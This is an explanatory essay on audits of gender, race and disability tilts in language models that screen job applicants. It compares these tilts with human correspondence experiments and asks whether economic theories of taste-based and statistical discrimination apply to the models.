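# Demographic preferences in tuned language models and theories of discrimination

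## How demographic tilts are measured and what has been found

Large language models are computer programs that learn to produce text by training on vast amounts of human writing. Some employers now use them to read job applications. The model can score a résumé, answer yes or no, or choose between two candidates. It shows a demographic tilt when it chooses members of one group more often than otherwise identical members of another. The term does not imply anything about why the difference arises or whether it is fair.

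Most recent audits find that language models lean towards Black candidates and towards women. This is unexpected because the models learned from text written in societies where, in controlled tests, employers call back Black applicants less often than white ones. Candidates who report a disability fare worse with humans and, on average, with models, though the models' penalty is far smaller. Economists usually explain why a person treats groups differently by either a preference about the group itself or an inference from the group to something unseen, such as ability. Models may also tilt because training meant to remove a bias overshot, a cause with no obvious human parallel.

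The language models that employers use have normally been tuned. Tuning starts with a base model, which has learned only to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. If asked to pick a job candidate, a base model continues the text in whichever way its training makes likely. Developers then usually train it to imitate supervised examples, which are requests paired with good answers. Next comes preference tuning, in which people, or another model standing in for them, judge which of two answers is better, and the developers adjust the model to make the favoured kind of answer more probable. The resulting tuned model follows instructions and behaves more or less as its developers and raters prefer.

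### The human benchmark

Economists developed ways to measure unequal treatment long before there were language models to test. In a correspondence experiment, researchers send employers applications that are identical except for a sign of group membership, and compare the responses. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. They took first names from Massachusetts birth records, kept those that were far more common in one racial group than in the other, dropped the few that people in a Chicago street survey did not associate with the intended group, and assigned the rest at random. Résumés with names like Emily Walsh or Greg Baker received callbacks 9.65 per cent of the time, compared with 6.45 per cent for résumés with names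 like Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones. Because the names were assigned at random, the gap can be attributed to them.

A newer American experiment, reported in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022), found a smaller racial gap. The researchers sent more than 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the country's largest companies. About 24 per cent got a response, and a distinctively Black name lowered the chance of one by 2.1 percentage points. A fifth of the firms accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women did equally well on average, but only because firms that favoured men offset firms that favoured women. The standard deviation of the gender gap across firms was 2.7 percentage points. An average gap near zero can therefore hide considerable discrimination by individual firms, and an average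 over language models can hide it in the same way.

Pooling such experiments takes a common unit. Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert (2021), in *The State of Hiring Discrimination*, use the discrimination ratio, which divides one group's rate of positive responses by the other's. If *a* of the *n* applications from the group of interest succeed, and *c* of the *m* applications from the comparison group, then

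$$\text{DR} = \frac{a/n}{c/m}.$$

A ratio of 0.75 means 25 per cent fewer positive responses. The meta-analysis uses the natural logarithm of this ratio, which puts equal treatment at zero and opposite effects of the same size equally far from it. For example, the logarithms of 0.75 and 1.33 are −0.29 and +0.29. Near zero, the log discrimination ratio is also close to the percentage difference, so +0.08 means roughly 8 per cent more positive responses. Bertrand and Mullainathan's result is about −0.40 on this scale, and that of Kline and colleagues is about −0.09.

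Lippens and colleagues gathered 306 experiments from 169 articles, covering over 900,000 fictitious job applications. Their estimates changed slightly between the working paper and the 2023 journal version. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) use the journal figures as their human benchmark. In these figures, women get 4 per cent more positive responses than men (a log ratio of +0.04), Black applicants 32 per cent fewer than white applicants (−0.38), and disabled applicants 41 per cent fewer than non-disabled applicants (−0.53).

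The figure for women is an average across occupations in which employers treat them differently. According to IZA World of Labor's *Hiring discrimination across vulnerable groups*, employers have tended to favour men for male-dominated jobs and women for female-dominated ones, and a worldwide penalty for women before 2009 has since become a slight advantage. The figure for disability may be too large. Experimenters choose vacancies for which the disability should not matter, but advertisements do not always show what the work involves, so some employers who rejected the disabled applicant may have had a job-related reason.

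### Two résumés, one choice

The audit by Wang and colleagues, from May 2026, applies the same logic to models on a very large scale. It covers 177 occupations, which account for nearly half of US employment, with 100 imaginary candidates for each. The researchers first created each candidate as a row of numbers. They sampled years of education, years of work experience and levels of the job's five most important general skills, on a scale from 0 to 7, using the job's description in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. They added a grade average and, where the occupation calls for particular technology skills, gave the candidate either all of them or none, with even odds.

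GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, helped turn the numbers into ordinary-looking résumés. For each occupation, it supplied suitable degree subjects and four job titles of increasing seniority. For each job a candidate had held, it wrote three or four bullet points that matched the candidate's skill levels and avoided names, pronouns and any hint of a demographic group. Candidates without experience got no work section. Because the general skills appear only in those bullet points, the model under test gets no information about them for these candidates.

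Every résumé came in eight versions, one for each combination of male or female, Black or white, and disabled or not. A short block near the top stated all three, next to a declaration of the right to work. This made 800 files per occupation, from which the researchers drew 400 random pairs, never pairing two versions of the same résumé. For each pair, the model received the job requirements and both résumés, in random order because position alone can sway an answer, and had to choose one by replying "1" or "2". Across 177 occupations, each model made 70,800 choices. The researchers tested 29 models, 9 base and 20 tuned. The tuned models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and members of the Llama, Qwen and Olmo families, most of which had newer successors by the end of 2026.

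Since the two people in a pair always differ in their qualifications, no single choice reveals a tilt. It has to come out of a regression. Wang and colleagues use a logit, the standard statistical model for a choice between two options:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{choose } i)}{P(\text{choose } j)} = \sum_{d} \beta_d\,(d_i - d_j) + (X_i - X_j)'\delta + \lambda\,(p_i - p_j)$$

The left side is the log odds that the model picks candidate *i* over candidate *j*. On the right, each *d* is 1 for a member of the relevant group (female, Black, disabled) and 0 for anyone else, *X* holds the qualifications, and *p* is the position in the prompt. Each variable enters as the difference between the two candidates, so anything they share cancels out.

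The coefficient for women is 0.119 in the tuned models. If *i* is a woman and *j* is a man who matches her in every other respect, all the other terms vanish and the log odds are 0.119. The odds are then e^0.119, or about 1.13, so the model picks the woman in 53 cases out of 100 and the man in 47. Because one of the two has to win, these odds are also the ratio of their selection rates, and the coefficient is a log discrimination ratio. The coefficient changes the probability of selection most when the candidates are closely matched. Where qualifications alone would give someone an 88.1 per cent chance against a weaker rival, being a woman rather than a man raises it to 89.3 per cent.

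Pooled over the 20 tuned models and 1,416,000 choices, the coefficients are +0.119 for female, +0.079 for Black and −0.066 for disabled candidates. The models choose women 13 per cent more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8 per cent more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6 per cent less often than those who report no disability. Every tuned model favours women, and all but two favour Black candidates. The models split on disability, although the average is clearly negative. The standard errors are small, about 0.006 or 0.007, but they reflect variation between occupations and don't indicate how a model outside the sample would behave.

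A year of education adds 0.122 to the log odds, so the tilts can be expressed as years of education. Being a woman has about the same effect as one extra year and being Black about the same as eight extra months, while having a disability is equivalent to having six to seven months less. These effects seem large partly because the models give education rather little weight. A year of work experience adds 0.522, so the advantage for women is equivalent to less than three months of experience. Bertrand and Mullainathan made the same kind of conversion and found that a white name had the same effect as about eight more years of experience, in a setting where one more year made little difference for anyone.

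Only the race effect reverses direction relative to the human benchmark. The disability penalty is about an eighth as large in the models as in humans, and the slight human preference for women roughly triples. The two sets of results are less comparable than their shared unit suggests, because an employer can call back both applicants or neither and has to guess race from a name, while the models had to pick exactly one applicant from files that stated race explicitly.

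### Audits that agree and audits that do not

In October 2026, newer models showed gender and race tilts in the same directions on a different task. In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had 18 models from 12 developers rate applicants one at a time, from 0 to 100, for a consumer loan, a final job interview and a rented apartment. Each prompt described the applicant, for example as a young Black woman from a Western country without an undergraduate degree, and gave a financial or work record that was the same for every applicant in that setting. Women scored 0.4 to 0.7 points higher than men, and Black applicants 0.9 to 1.6 points higher than white ones. All 18 models favoured Black applicants in hiring and housing, but the credit results were less uniform. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, rated Black applicants lower for credit.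 Disability was not among the attributes tested.

The finding in Chupilkin's title is mostly the sum of separate effects of gender, race and education. For the job interview, Black women with degrees score 3.66 points higher than white men without degrees. The separate effects are 0.37 points for gender, 1.14 for race and 2.13 for a degree, which add up to 3.64. The degree therefore accounts for more than half of the gap, and there is little sign in the averages that models treat white men without degrees worse than the three effects together would predict.

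*AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (An et al., VoxDev, 2025) describes an experiment in which five models each scored about 361,000 résumés from 0 to 100. The résumés had randomly assigned experience, education and skills, and only the names signalled gender and race. Women scored higher than men. Compared with white men, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave white women 0.22 points more and Black women 0.38 points more, but Black men 0.30 points less. Averaged over the two sexes, the effect of a Black name is only about −0.07 points, because it raises women's scores and lowers men's. An audit that reported race and gender separately would have missed most of this pattern. It is unclear how many of the models penalised Black men, since the article attributes the penalty to most of them in one passage and to all five in another.

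Wang and colleagues looked for interactions of this kind and found no significant ones. In their tuned models, a Black man's advantage over a white man is about as large as a Black woman's advantage over a white woman.

Earlier work found tilts towards white and male names in another kind of model. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models, which convert a text into a list of numbers so that a search system can rank documents by how closely they match a query. Résumés with Black-associated names tended to match the job description less closely. Female-associated names came out ahead in just 11.1 per cent of cases, a figure that Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) cite in *Before a Human Reads the Name*. These results are weak evidence about tuned chat models.

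Keita and colleagues' own audit, from November 2026, is harder to dismiss. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous public résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary. The models, already old by then, were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and one each from DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral. Each model answered both as a regular recruiter and as a senior expert with fairness training. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98 to 2.82 per cent.

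But the male and female versions differed in wording as well as in name, title and pronouns. One man was described as a "technical" professional and "technical lead", while his female counterpart, with the same work history, was described as an "understanding" professional and "people manager". Keita and colleagues tested the two effects separately on 300 of the résumés, with four of the models, by pairing each name line with each wording. Male-coded wording raised the salary in all eight combinations of model and role. With the wording held fixed, a male name line raised it detectably in four of the eight, by about 1.2 to 2.0 per cent. So some of these models favour men on pay, but less generally than the first result suggests.

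Several of these audits tested GPT-3.5, so comparing them helps show how much the results depend on the method. An and co-authors found that it scores women higher, while in Keita and colleagues' experiment it gives men the higher salary. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) puts a yes-or-no question to thirteen models, and GPT-3.5's rate of yes answers is 1.92 percentage points higher for men than for women. It is the only one of the thirteen that significantly favours men, and the only one that favours white candidates. Two others show no gender gap, and Claude 3 Haiku favours women most, by 5.80 points. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* mentions two résumé-screening studies that used the same dated version of GPT-3.5. One found extensive gender and racial bias, and the other found neither. Because the model was the same, the difference must come from what the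 researchers asked it and what they showed it.

| Audit | What the model does | How the file signals the group | Gender tilt | Racial tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | picks one of two résumés | stated labels | towards women | towards Black candidates |
| Chupilkin | rates one applicant | stated labels | towards women | towards Black applicants |
| An and co-authors, in VoxDev | scores one résumé | names | towards women | against Black men |
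| Keita and colleagues | estimates a salary | names, pronouns, affiliations, wording | towards men | varies by model |

The task probably explains a good part of the split over gender. A salary estimate is partly a forecast of what the market pays. Women earn less than comparable men in many labour markets, so an accurate forecast would be lower for a woman, and a model could produce it and still pick her for the interview. The form of the answer also matters, because a forced choice turns a slight preference into a countable number of wins, while a score can hide it. Chupilkin's hiring ratings averaged 94.68 out of 100, and one in seven hit the maximum, which leaves little room for candidates' scores to differ. Audits also report effects in different units, such as rating points, percentages of salary and log ratios, so only the direction of the effects can be compared across tasks, not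 their size.

On race, the signal looks like the better explanation. Both audits with a broad tilt towards Black candidates state race explicitly. A name also conveys other things, such as social class, so Bertrand and Mullainathan checked whether the education of mothers who chose a given name could account for its callback rate, and found that it explained little, if any, of it. They also avoided using memberships in minority organisations as a signal because these convey more than race. Keita and colleagues do use them, with a different clause for each ethnic group, and when they asked four models to identify the groups, the models recognised the white versions as white in only 8 per cent of answers. Both problems make a racial gap in that experiment hard to interpret.

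Subtler signals can even reverse the result. Hofmann and colleagues (2024), cited by Keita and colleagues, found that models suggested less prestigious jobs for people who wrote in African American English. Chupilkin notes that the same work found favourable portrayals when race was explicit. An explicit label may therefore trigger whatever tuning instilled about race, while a name or a dialect does not. This is conjecture, since none of the four audits in the table gave the same models the same résumés with a label in one version and only a name in the other.

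A résumé without a name is not a neutral baseline either. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compares named résumés with nameless copies. Gemini-fast rated an underqualified candidate lower when the résumé had a name, whether male or female, while Claude-fast rated a well-qualified candidate higher in both cases. A model can thus react strongly to the presence of a name and still show no gender tilt, because a tilt is the difference between named men and named women, regardless of how either group compares with nameless candidates.

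### Identical candidates and real applicants

All these audits compare candidates whom the researchers made otherwise identical. They don't measure who ends up with the jobs, because real applicants differ in many ways at once. Bertrand and Mullainathan ran an experiment because employers see far more of an applicant than any survey records. A racial gap in actual employment might therefore stem from unequal treatment or from something that employers saw and researchers did not.

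Equal totals also don't rule out a tilt. By Wang and colleagues' estimates, a woman with a little under three months less experience than an otherwise equal man is as likely to be chosen as he is. If the women in an applicant pool had that much less experience on average, a model with no tilt would choose more men, while a tuned model would choose men and women in roughly equal numbers. An auditor who only counted the people chosen by the tuned model would report no problem.

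Estimating the real consequences of a tilt requires assumptions, which An and co-authors state. If an employer advances every résumé that scores at least 80, as about 35 per cent of those in the study do, GPT-3.5 Turbo's small score differences raise Black women's chances of advancing by 1.7 percentage points and white women's by 1.4, and lower Black men's by 1.4. The researchers estimate that this could affect 190,000 Black women, 820,000 white women and 150,000 Black men in the US labour force. The percentage points follow from the experiment and the cut-off. The head counts also assume that employers everywhere use a model with this tilt and follow its scores, and that real applicants resemble résumés with randomly assigned credentials. Chupilkin is more cautious and leaves open whether lower ratings reduce anyone's access to credit, work or housing.

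The narrow measurement still matters under US law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race or sex, among other grounds. Kline and colleagues read it to mean that an employer who lets an applicant's perceived race or sex influence the decision to contact them has nominally broken the law, whatever the motive.

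## Taste-based discrimination and whether a model can have a taste

Economists classify discrimination by its motive, which the law may set aside. In taste-based discrimination, an employer treats groups differently because of a preference about the groups themselves, regardless of what the employer believes about their ability. The American economist Gary Becker built the standard model of it in his 1957 book *The Economics of Discrimination*. Applying the idea to a language model raises the questions of whether the audits show the pattern that a taste would produce and whether "taste" means anything for a system that neither gains nor loses by its choices.

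### Becker's employer

An employer with a taste against a group acts as if its members cost more than their wage. If a worker from the group earns *w*, the employer decides as though the cost were

$$w(1+d),$$

where *d* is the employer's discrimination coefficient. Take two equally productive workers, one from the disliked group who would accept $18 an hour and one from another group who wants $20. With *d* = 0.25, the employer counts the cheaper worker as costing $22.50 and hires the other, giving up $2 an hour. The employer would keep doing so until the other worker asked for more than $22.50, so *d* is the largest premium, as a share of the wage, that this employer will pay to avoid the group. With *d* = 0.05, the cheaper worker counts as costing $18.90 and gets the job. In the teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the dividing line is the wage gap divided by the lower wage, here 2/18,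 or about 0.11.

In his encyclopedia article *Discrimination, Economic*, Becker measures the strength of a prejudice by how much people give up to satisfy it. A taste can also favour a group. *Discrimination, Taste For* explains that economists call it nepotism when someone gives up income to stay close to a group.

Competition should work against employers with a taste for discrimination, because employers without it hire the cheaper workers, earn more and can buy out their prejudiced rivals. Onuchic (2023), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, describes how Kenneth Arrow made this the main theoretical criticism of Becker's model, which seems to imply that wage gaps between equally productive Black and white workers are temporary. Later theorists explained lasting gaps by adding friction. In Dan Black's 1995 model, finding a job takes time. If some employers refuse to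 hire Black workers, those workers have less to gain from searching further and will accept lower pay, so even unprejudiced employers offer them less. The prejudiced firms can then stay in business.

The taste for discrimination may belong to customers or fellow employees rather than the employer. In his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life* (1992), Becker gives the example of a customer who prefers not to deal with a Black car salesman. An unprejudiced dealer may lose sales by hiring a Black salesman, and may therefore discriminate for profit. Becker thought that customers and fellow employees were far more important sources of discrimination than employers. He saw no reason to expect competition to remove their tastes unless firms and markets could segregate efficiently.

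A language model's closest equivalent to customers is the people it serves, including the raters whose judgements shaped it during preference tuning. If the raters rewarded answers that favour women, the resulting tilt reflects their tastes, and calling it "the model's own taste" would be misleading. The selection rates would be the same whether the taste was the raters' or the model's.

### The price of a tilt

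A model pays no wages, but it does weigh one feature of a candidate against another. In the 2026 audit by Wang and colleagues, the coefficient was 0.119 for women and 0.122 for a year of education, so being a woman counted about as much as one more year of education. This ratio corresponds to Becker's *d*, but is measured in years of schooling instead of as a share of the wage. Dividing by other coefficients gives the same effect in other units, such as a quarter of a standard deviation in grade average.

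Stating the tilt as a ratio of coefficients also corrects for differences in how randomly models choose. In a logit, more random choices make every coefficient smaller. Base models choose almost at random in this task, and tuning raises the weights on both qualifications and demographics. Dividing one coefficient by another cancels any scaling they share. The table gives these ratios for the ten matched pairs, each a base model and the tuned model made from it, using the coefficients Wang and colleagues report.

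| Candidate | Effect on log odds, base → tuned | Price in education, base → tuned | Price in work experience, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | +0.026 → +0.126 | +1.2 → +1.3 years | +3.3 → +3.8 months |
| Black | +0.019 → +0.096 | +0.9 → +1.0 years | +2.4 → +2.9 months |
| Disabled | −0.035 → −0.087 | −1.6 → −0.9 years | −4.4 → −2.6 months |

Tuning makes the effect of being a woman on the log odds about five times as large, but its education equivalent, the amount of education with an effect of the same size, hardly changes. For disability, the penalty in log odds more than doubles while its education equivalent falls by over 40 per cent, because tuning raised the weight on education and experience even more than the weight on disability. The log odds are the better guide to how often a disabled applicant loses to an equal rival, while the education equivalent better shows how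 much the disability counts relative to everything else in the file. The base models' education equivalents are rough, since each is one small, noisy coefficient divided by another and the regression explains practically none of those models' choices.

### The argument from constancy

Trading gender against education does not by itself show a taste, since an employer who used gender only to guess at ability would do so too. The usual argument for a taste adds two premises, that the tilt toward one gender is the same whatever the candidates' qualifications and that it persists under full information about their ability. Someone who was only guessing would rely on gender less as they learned more about a candidate, so on this argument a tilt that does not shrink must reflect a preference.

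Wang, Wu and colleagues turned this reasoning into a test in *JobFair* (2024). (Two of them also worked on the 2026 audit.) They took 300 real résumés, 100 each from healthcare, finance and construction, and removed all information about gender. They then made three versions of each: one with the line "Gender: Male", one with "Gender: Female" and one with neither. Ten models, all now long superseded, scored every version from 0 to 10. The researchers ranked each résumé's three versions by score from 1 (best) to 3, with ties sharing the average rank.

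They call a difference in average outcome between the male and female versions a level bias, and a difference in how widely the outcomes vary a spread bias. A level bias counts as "statistical" if it changes with the non-demographic content of the résumé and as "taste-based" if it does not. To tell which, they cut the résumés to roughly 10, 40 and 60 per cent of their content and estimated

$$D_{it} = \alpha_i + \beta \log(I_{it}) + u_{it}.$$

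Here *D* is the rank gap between the male and female versions of résumé *i* at length *t*, *I* is the number of words left, and *u* is an error term. A nonzero β indicates statistical bias, and α is meant to measure taste.

All ten models ranked the female versions higher on average, and in seven the difference was significant in at least one industry. None showed a spread bias. GPT-4o had the widest gap, with an average rank of about 1.64 for women and 2.09 for men. In eight of the ten models, β did not differ significantly from zero, and Wang, Wu and colleagues concluded that these models' bias was taste-based.

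The résumés without a gender line help separate a dislike of men from nepotism towards women. GPT-3.5 ranked women's résumés about level with the unlabelled ones and men's well below, which looks like a dislike of men. GPT-4o ranked women's résumés far above the unlabelled ones and men's somewhat above, so stating any gender seems to have helped, and women gained most. A forced choice between a man and a woman, as in the 2026 audit, cannot separate dislike from nepotism because it shows only the model's relative preference between the two candidates.

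The "taste-based" verdict is weaker than it sounds. Because the researchers ran about a hundred tests, they reported an effect only if its p-value was below 0.0005. This strict cut-off guards against false findings of bias, but it also makes the "taste-based" label easier to apply, because a model is given that label when the test finds no effect. At the ordinary 5 per cent level, β differs from zero in four of the eight models. In GPT-4o, one of the four, a tenfold increase in length widens the gap by 0.15 ranks, about a third of its gap on full résumés.

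The test also varies only the length of the résumé. Claude 3 Haiku counts as taste-based, but it ranked women 0.39 ahead of men in healthcare and very slightly behind them in construction. The job applied for is also non-demographic content, so this model doesn't meet the definition of taste-based.

Another problem is that α is the gap the equation predicts for a one-word résumé, where the logarithm is zero, whereas a taste should be the gap that remains when information is plentiful. By this measure, Llama 3 8B has a taste against women, even though it ranked women's full résumés above men's in all three industries.

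The 2026 audit, which has far more data, contradicts the premise of constancy. In its tuned models, one standard deviation more general skill adds 0.129 more to a woman's log odds than to a man's, which is slightly more than the average advantage for women. The advantage roughly doubles if both candidates are one standard deviation above average in skill, and roughly disappears if both are one below. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) found a related pattern, in which average discrimination against minority groups was minimal but the same signs of productivity carried different weight for different groups.

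This does not rule out a taste, because tastes can vary. In his Nobel lecture, Becker mentions employees who refuse to work *under* a woman, but they might not object to working beside one. In his encyclopedia article, he suggests that prejudice was greater against Black workers who had advanced further. Even with a constant *d*, the amount an employer will pay to avoid someone rises with the wage.

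The evidence on the premise about information is more favourable to a taste. The tuned models' advantage for women is 0.136 in log odds when candidates have a work history, which is where the 2026 résumés reveal general skills, and 0.096 when they have none. If the advantage came only from inferring that women are abler when information is missing, it should shrink when résumés reveal more, but it grows. Still, no résumé provides full information. Even a detailed one leaves out how reliable someone is and how long they will stay, so a model could go on inferring such things from gender.

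Suppose, though, that both premises held as far as anyone could check. They would still not prove a taste. Let *q* be the quality that a model infers from the rest of the file. With a taste of size *t* for women, it picks the woman whenever

$$q_{\text{woman}} + t > q_{\text{man}}.$$

Now replace the taste with a false belief that women are better workers by a fixed amount *b*, whatever the résumé contains. The rule becomes

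$$q_{\text{woman}} + b > q_{\text{man}}.$$

If *b* equals *t*, the two rules produce the same choice for every pair of candidates. More information would gradually weaken a belief that responds to evidence, but not one that ignores it. Distinguishing a belief that ignores evidence from a taste requires evidence about the belief itself.

### A taste without a cost

Even without such a belief, the word "taste" is open to an objection from Becker's own theory. In his model, an employer gives up profits to satisfy the preference. His wider method assumes that people "maximize welfare as they conceive it", so satisfying a taste makes them better off by their own standards. A language model has no profits to give up, and there is no established sense in which picking one résumé over another makes it better off, so "taste" seems to be just another name for the coefficient.

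A model's willingness to trade a year of a candidate's education for a preferred demographic does not settle whether it has a taste for discrimination, because the employer bears the loss if the model picks a slightly less qualified candidate. How much someone discriminates when they lose nothing by it is a poor measure of how much they would give up to discriminate. Becker's encyclopedia article covers a similar case, in which a minimum wage or an equal-pay law stops a group's hourly pay from falling. Avoiding the group then costs employers nothing, and those with a taste for discrimination discriminate more.

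Becker defended his concept of prejudice as "behavioristic", inferred from what people do, so it does not require evidence of a feeling. Without his requirement that the chooser pay, a taste is a stable weight on group membership, which shifts the decision by a predictable amount that can be stated as a price. A model can have a taste in this sense. Knowing the weight makes it possible to predict choices between new pairs of candidates and to compare models. But the weight has to be stable, and the evidence for that is mixed. The advantage for women varies with skill, and GPT-3.5 scored women's résumés higher in one audit but suggested higher salaries for men in another.

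The behavioural reading loses the contrast between taste and inference, which was the point of the term "taste", because a fixed belief produces a stable weight as easily as a liking does. It also doesn't explain where the weight comes from. Becker's theory has the same gap, since it simply assumes the prejudice, according to the Open University's *Economics explains discrimination in the labour market*. With models, researchers can at least look for the source by comparing them before and after tuning.

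The prediction that competition weakens taste-based discrimination also fails for models. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019), a report by a Computing Community Consortium task force, argues that policy should depend on the source of discrimination. It says that competition between decision makers with different tastes weakens taste-based discrimination, while better information may weaken statistical discrimination. Competition can reduce a model's tilt only if the tilt harms somebody who can switch to a less tilted rival. The employer's loss is probably too small to notice, since in the 2026 audit the preference for women is worth less than three months of experience. An employer who noticed would find no neutral alternative among the 20 tuned models, all of which favour women. The developer loses only if customers leave. If customers or raters like the tilt, competition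 between developers will preserve it, just as it preserves discrimination by a car dealer whose customers are prejudiced.

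## Statistical discrimination from accurate and inaccurate beliefs

In statistical discrimination, an employer cares only about how well a candidate will do the job, but can't observe this directly and so estimates it partly from beliefs about the candidate's group. An employer can discriminate this way without preferring any group. For a language model, "belief" here means only the expectation about a group that its choices imply. If beliefs explain the differences in treatment found in the audits, the models act as though women and Black candidates were more capable than others with the same résumé, and disabled candidates less capable.

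### Ability, signals and group averages

The American economist Edmund Phelps proposed the standard model in 1972, and Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain refined it in 1977. Each candidate has an ability *q* that the employer cannot see. Within a group, ability follows a normal, bell-shaped distribution with mean *m*. The employer does see a signal, such as a test score or a whole résumé,

$$s = q + e,$$

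where *e* is noise that averages zero and has nothing to do with ability. The reliability of the signal, *r*, is the share of the variation in signals that comes from real differences in ability:

$$r = \frac{\text{Var}(q)}{\text{Var}(q) + \text{Var}(e)}.$$

A perfect signal has a reliability of 1, and pure noise has a reliability of 0.

Someone with a signal of *s* appears to be *s* − *m* better than the group's average. Part of that lead is ability and part is luck. With normal distributions, the part due to ability is on average a fraction *r* of the lead, so the best estimate is

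$$E(q \mid s) = m + r(s - m) = (1-r)\,m + r\,s.$$

The employer's estimate is a weighted average of their belief about the group and the information in the person's file. The belief about the group gets more weight when the file is less reliable.

The table compares two fictional groups, A and B. In the first row, they differ in mean ability. In the other two rows, they have the same mean ability, but B's signals are more reliable.

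| Difference between the groups | Signal of both candidates | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means of 50 (A) and 45 (B), both with *r* = 0.6 | 60 | 56 | 54 |
| Both means 50, *r* = 0.6 (A) and 0.8 (B) | 60 | 56 | 58 |
| Both means 50, *r* = 0.6 (A) and 0.8 (B) | 40 | 44 | 42 |

When the two groups' signals are equally reliable, a difference in means favours the same group by two points at every signal. A difference in reliability favours B among strong candidates and A among weak ones, because the employer gives more weight to B's signals, whether high or low.

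Aigner and Cain objected to calling that last case discrimination. If pay equals expected ability, each group's average pay equals its average ability, so two groups with the same average ability earn the same on average, however much the reliability of their signals differs. Onuchic explains that this equality no longer holds when pay is not proportional to expected ability. If pay rises faster than expected ability, for instance, the group with the more reliable signal earns more on average, because its estimates are more spread out and high estimates raise pay more than equally low ones reduce it.

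An audit complicates this further, because the researchers give both groups the same résumés instead of letting each group produce its own. If the average résumé has a signal of *s̄* and both groups have a mean of *m*, B's average lead over A is

$$(r_B - r_A)(\bar{s} - m).$$

With the reliabilities in the table, the lead is zero if the average résumé scores 50 and two points if it scores 60. Unequal reliability can therefore produce an overall lead for one group in an audit, but only if the invented candidates are better or worse, on average, than the model expects. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, women's advantage grows with skill, as it would if reliability were higher for women. But a model whose estimates followed this rule would also favour men among weak candidates.

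### Accurate beliefs, false beliefs and stereotypes

The formula works with any value of *m* the employer believes, correct or not. If the groups' real means are 50 and 45, the estimates of 56 and 54 are correct on average. B candidates with a signal of 60 then have a mean ability of 54, and an employer who ignored the group would predict ability less accurately. But a member of B whose ability is 60 is still rated below an equally able member of A with the same signal.

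An accurate belief can also create the difference it describes. Onuchic traces this idea to Kenneth Arrow and sets out a 1993 version by Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury. Workers decide whether to pay for training, and employers see only an imperfect sign of who did. If employers expect few B workers to train, they give the sign less weight when a B worker shows it. B workers then gain less from training, so fewer of them train, and the expectation comes true even though the groups started out identical. In this model, employers and B workers would both be better off if they could jointly move to the outcome in which more of those workers train. An audit cannot reproduce this process because invented candidates don't respond to how models treat them.

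Now suppose that both real means are 50 but the employer wrongly believes that B's is 45. The employer estimates 54 for a B candidate with a signal of 60, when the correct estimate is 56. This is inaccurate statistical discrimination. An employer for whom 45 was correct would make the same choices, so we cannot tell from the choices alone whether the belief is true. We also need evidence about how members of the groups actually perform. Wang and colleagues leave open whether the models' inferences are accurate. In their audit, every candidate's skills came from the same random draw regardless of group, so any inference from group to hidden skill was wrong about those candidates, though it might be right about real applicants.

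Some economists use "stereotype" to mean a false belief with some truth in it. Pedro Bordalo and co-authors proposed in 2016 that people judge a group by whatever is more common in it than in a comparison group, even if it is rare in both. Suppose 10 per cent of B workers and 5 per cent of A workers quit within a year. Quitting is twice as common in B, so people come to think of B workers as quitters, although 90 per cent of them stay.

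One simple formula for exaggerated stereotypes multiplies the true frequency of each level of ability in a group by a power, θ, of the ratio between its frequency in that group and in the other. With normal distributions of equal spread, this pushes each group's believed mean away from the other's by θ times the real gap. If the real means are 50 and 45 and θ is 0.5, the believed means are 52.5 and 42.5, a gap in the right direction but twice the real size. If one person from each group has a signal of 60 with a reliability of 0.6, their estimated abilities are 57 and 53, a gap of four points instead of the two that accurate beliefs would give. The formula produces no gap when the groups are equal, so a tilt between equal groups needs another explanation.

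### How inference could favour women and Black candidates

The simplest belief that would lead a model to favour women is that they are more productive on average, perhaps because they are more conscientious. It is harder to see how a model would learn the same kind of belief about Black candidates from text written in societies where employers tend to act on the opposite belief.

A different argument doesn't need a belief that either group is abler. The same credential implies more ability if it was harder to obtain. If managers promote women less readily than men, a woman who has reached a senior post has probably cleared a higher bar than a man in the same post. In the terms of the model, suppose the employer thinks that earlier judges, such as teachers and managers, mark members of B down by *h* points. A signal of *s* from a B candidate is then worth *s* + *h*, and the estimate is

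$$(1-r)\,m_B + r\,(s+h).$$

This correction can outweigh a low opinion of the group. Suppose the employer believes that A's mean is 50 and B's is 45, and that earlier judges marked B down by 5. Both candidates have a signal of 60.

| Reliability of the record | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 54 | 53 | −1 |
| 0.6 | 56 | 57 | +1 |
| 0.8 | 58 | 61 | +3 |

B loses when the record contains little information, because the low group mean dominates, but wins as the record becomes more informative and the correction matters more.

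Aislinn Bohren, Alex Imas and Michael Rosenberg found such a reversal among people in *The Dynamics of Discrimination* (2019). They posted content to a large online platform from accounts with randomly assigned male or female names and different histories of evaluation by other users. Women's posts did worse than men's when the account had no history, and better when it had a run of good evaluations. Onuchic describes the model behind the experiment, in which each evaluator sees both the work and the reports of earlier evaluators, who may be biased. Bohren and co-authors concluded that biased beliefs were involved. Intuitively, later evaluators would favor women to compensate only if they thought earlier ones had been too harsh, and earlier evaluators would not have been too harsh if their beliefs about women had been accurate.

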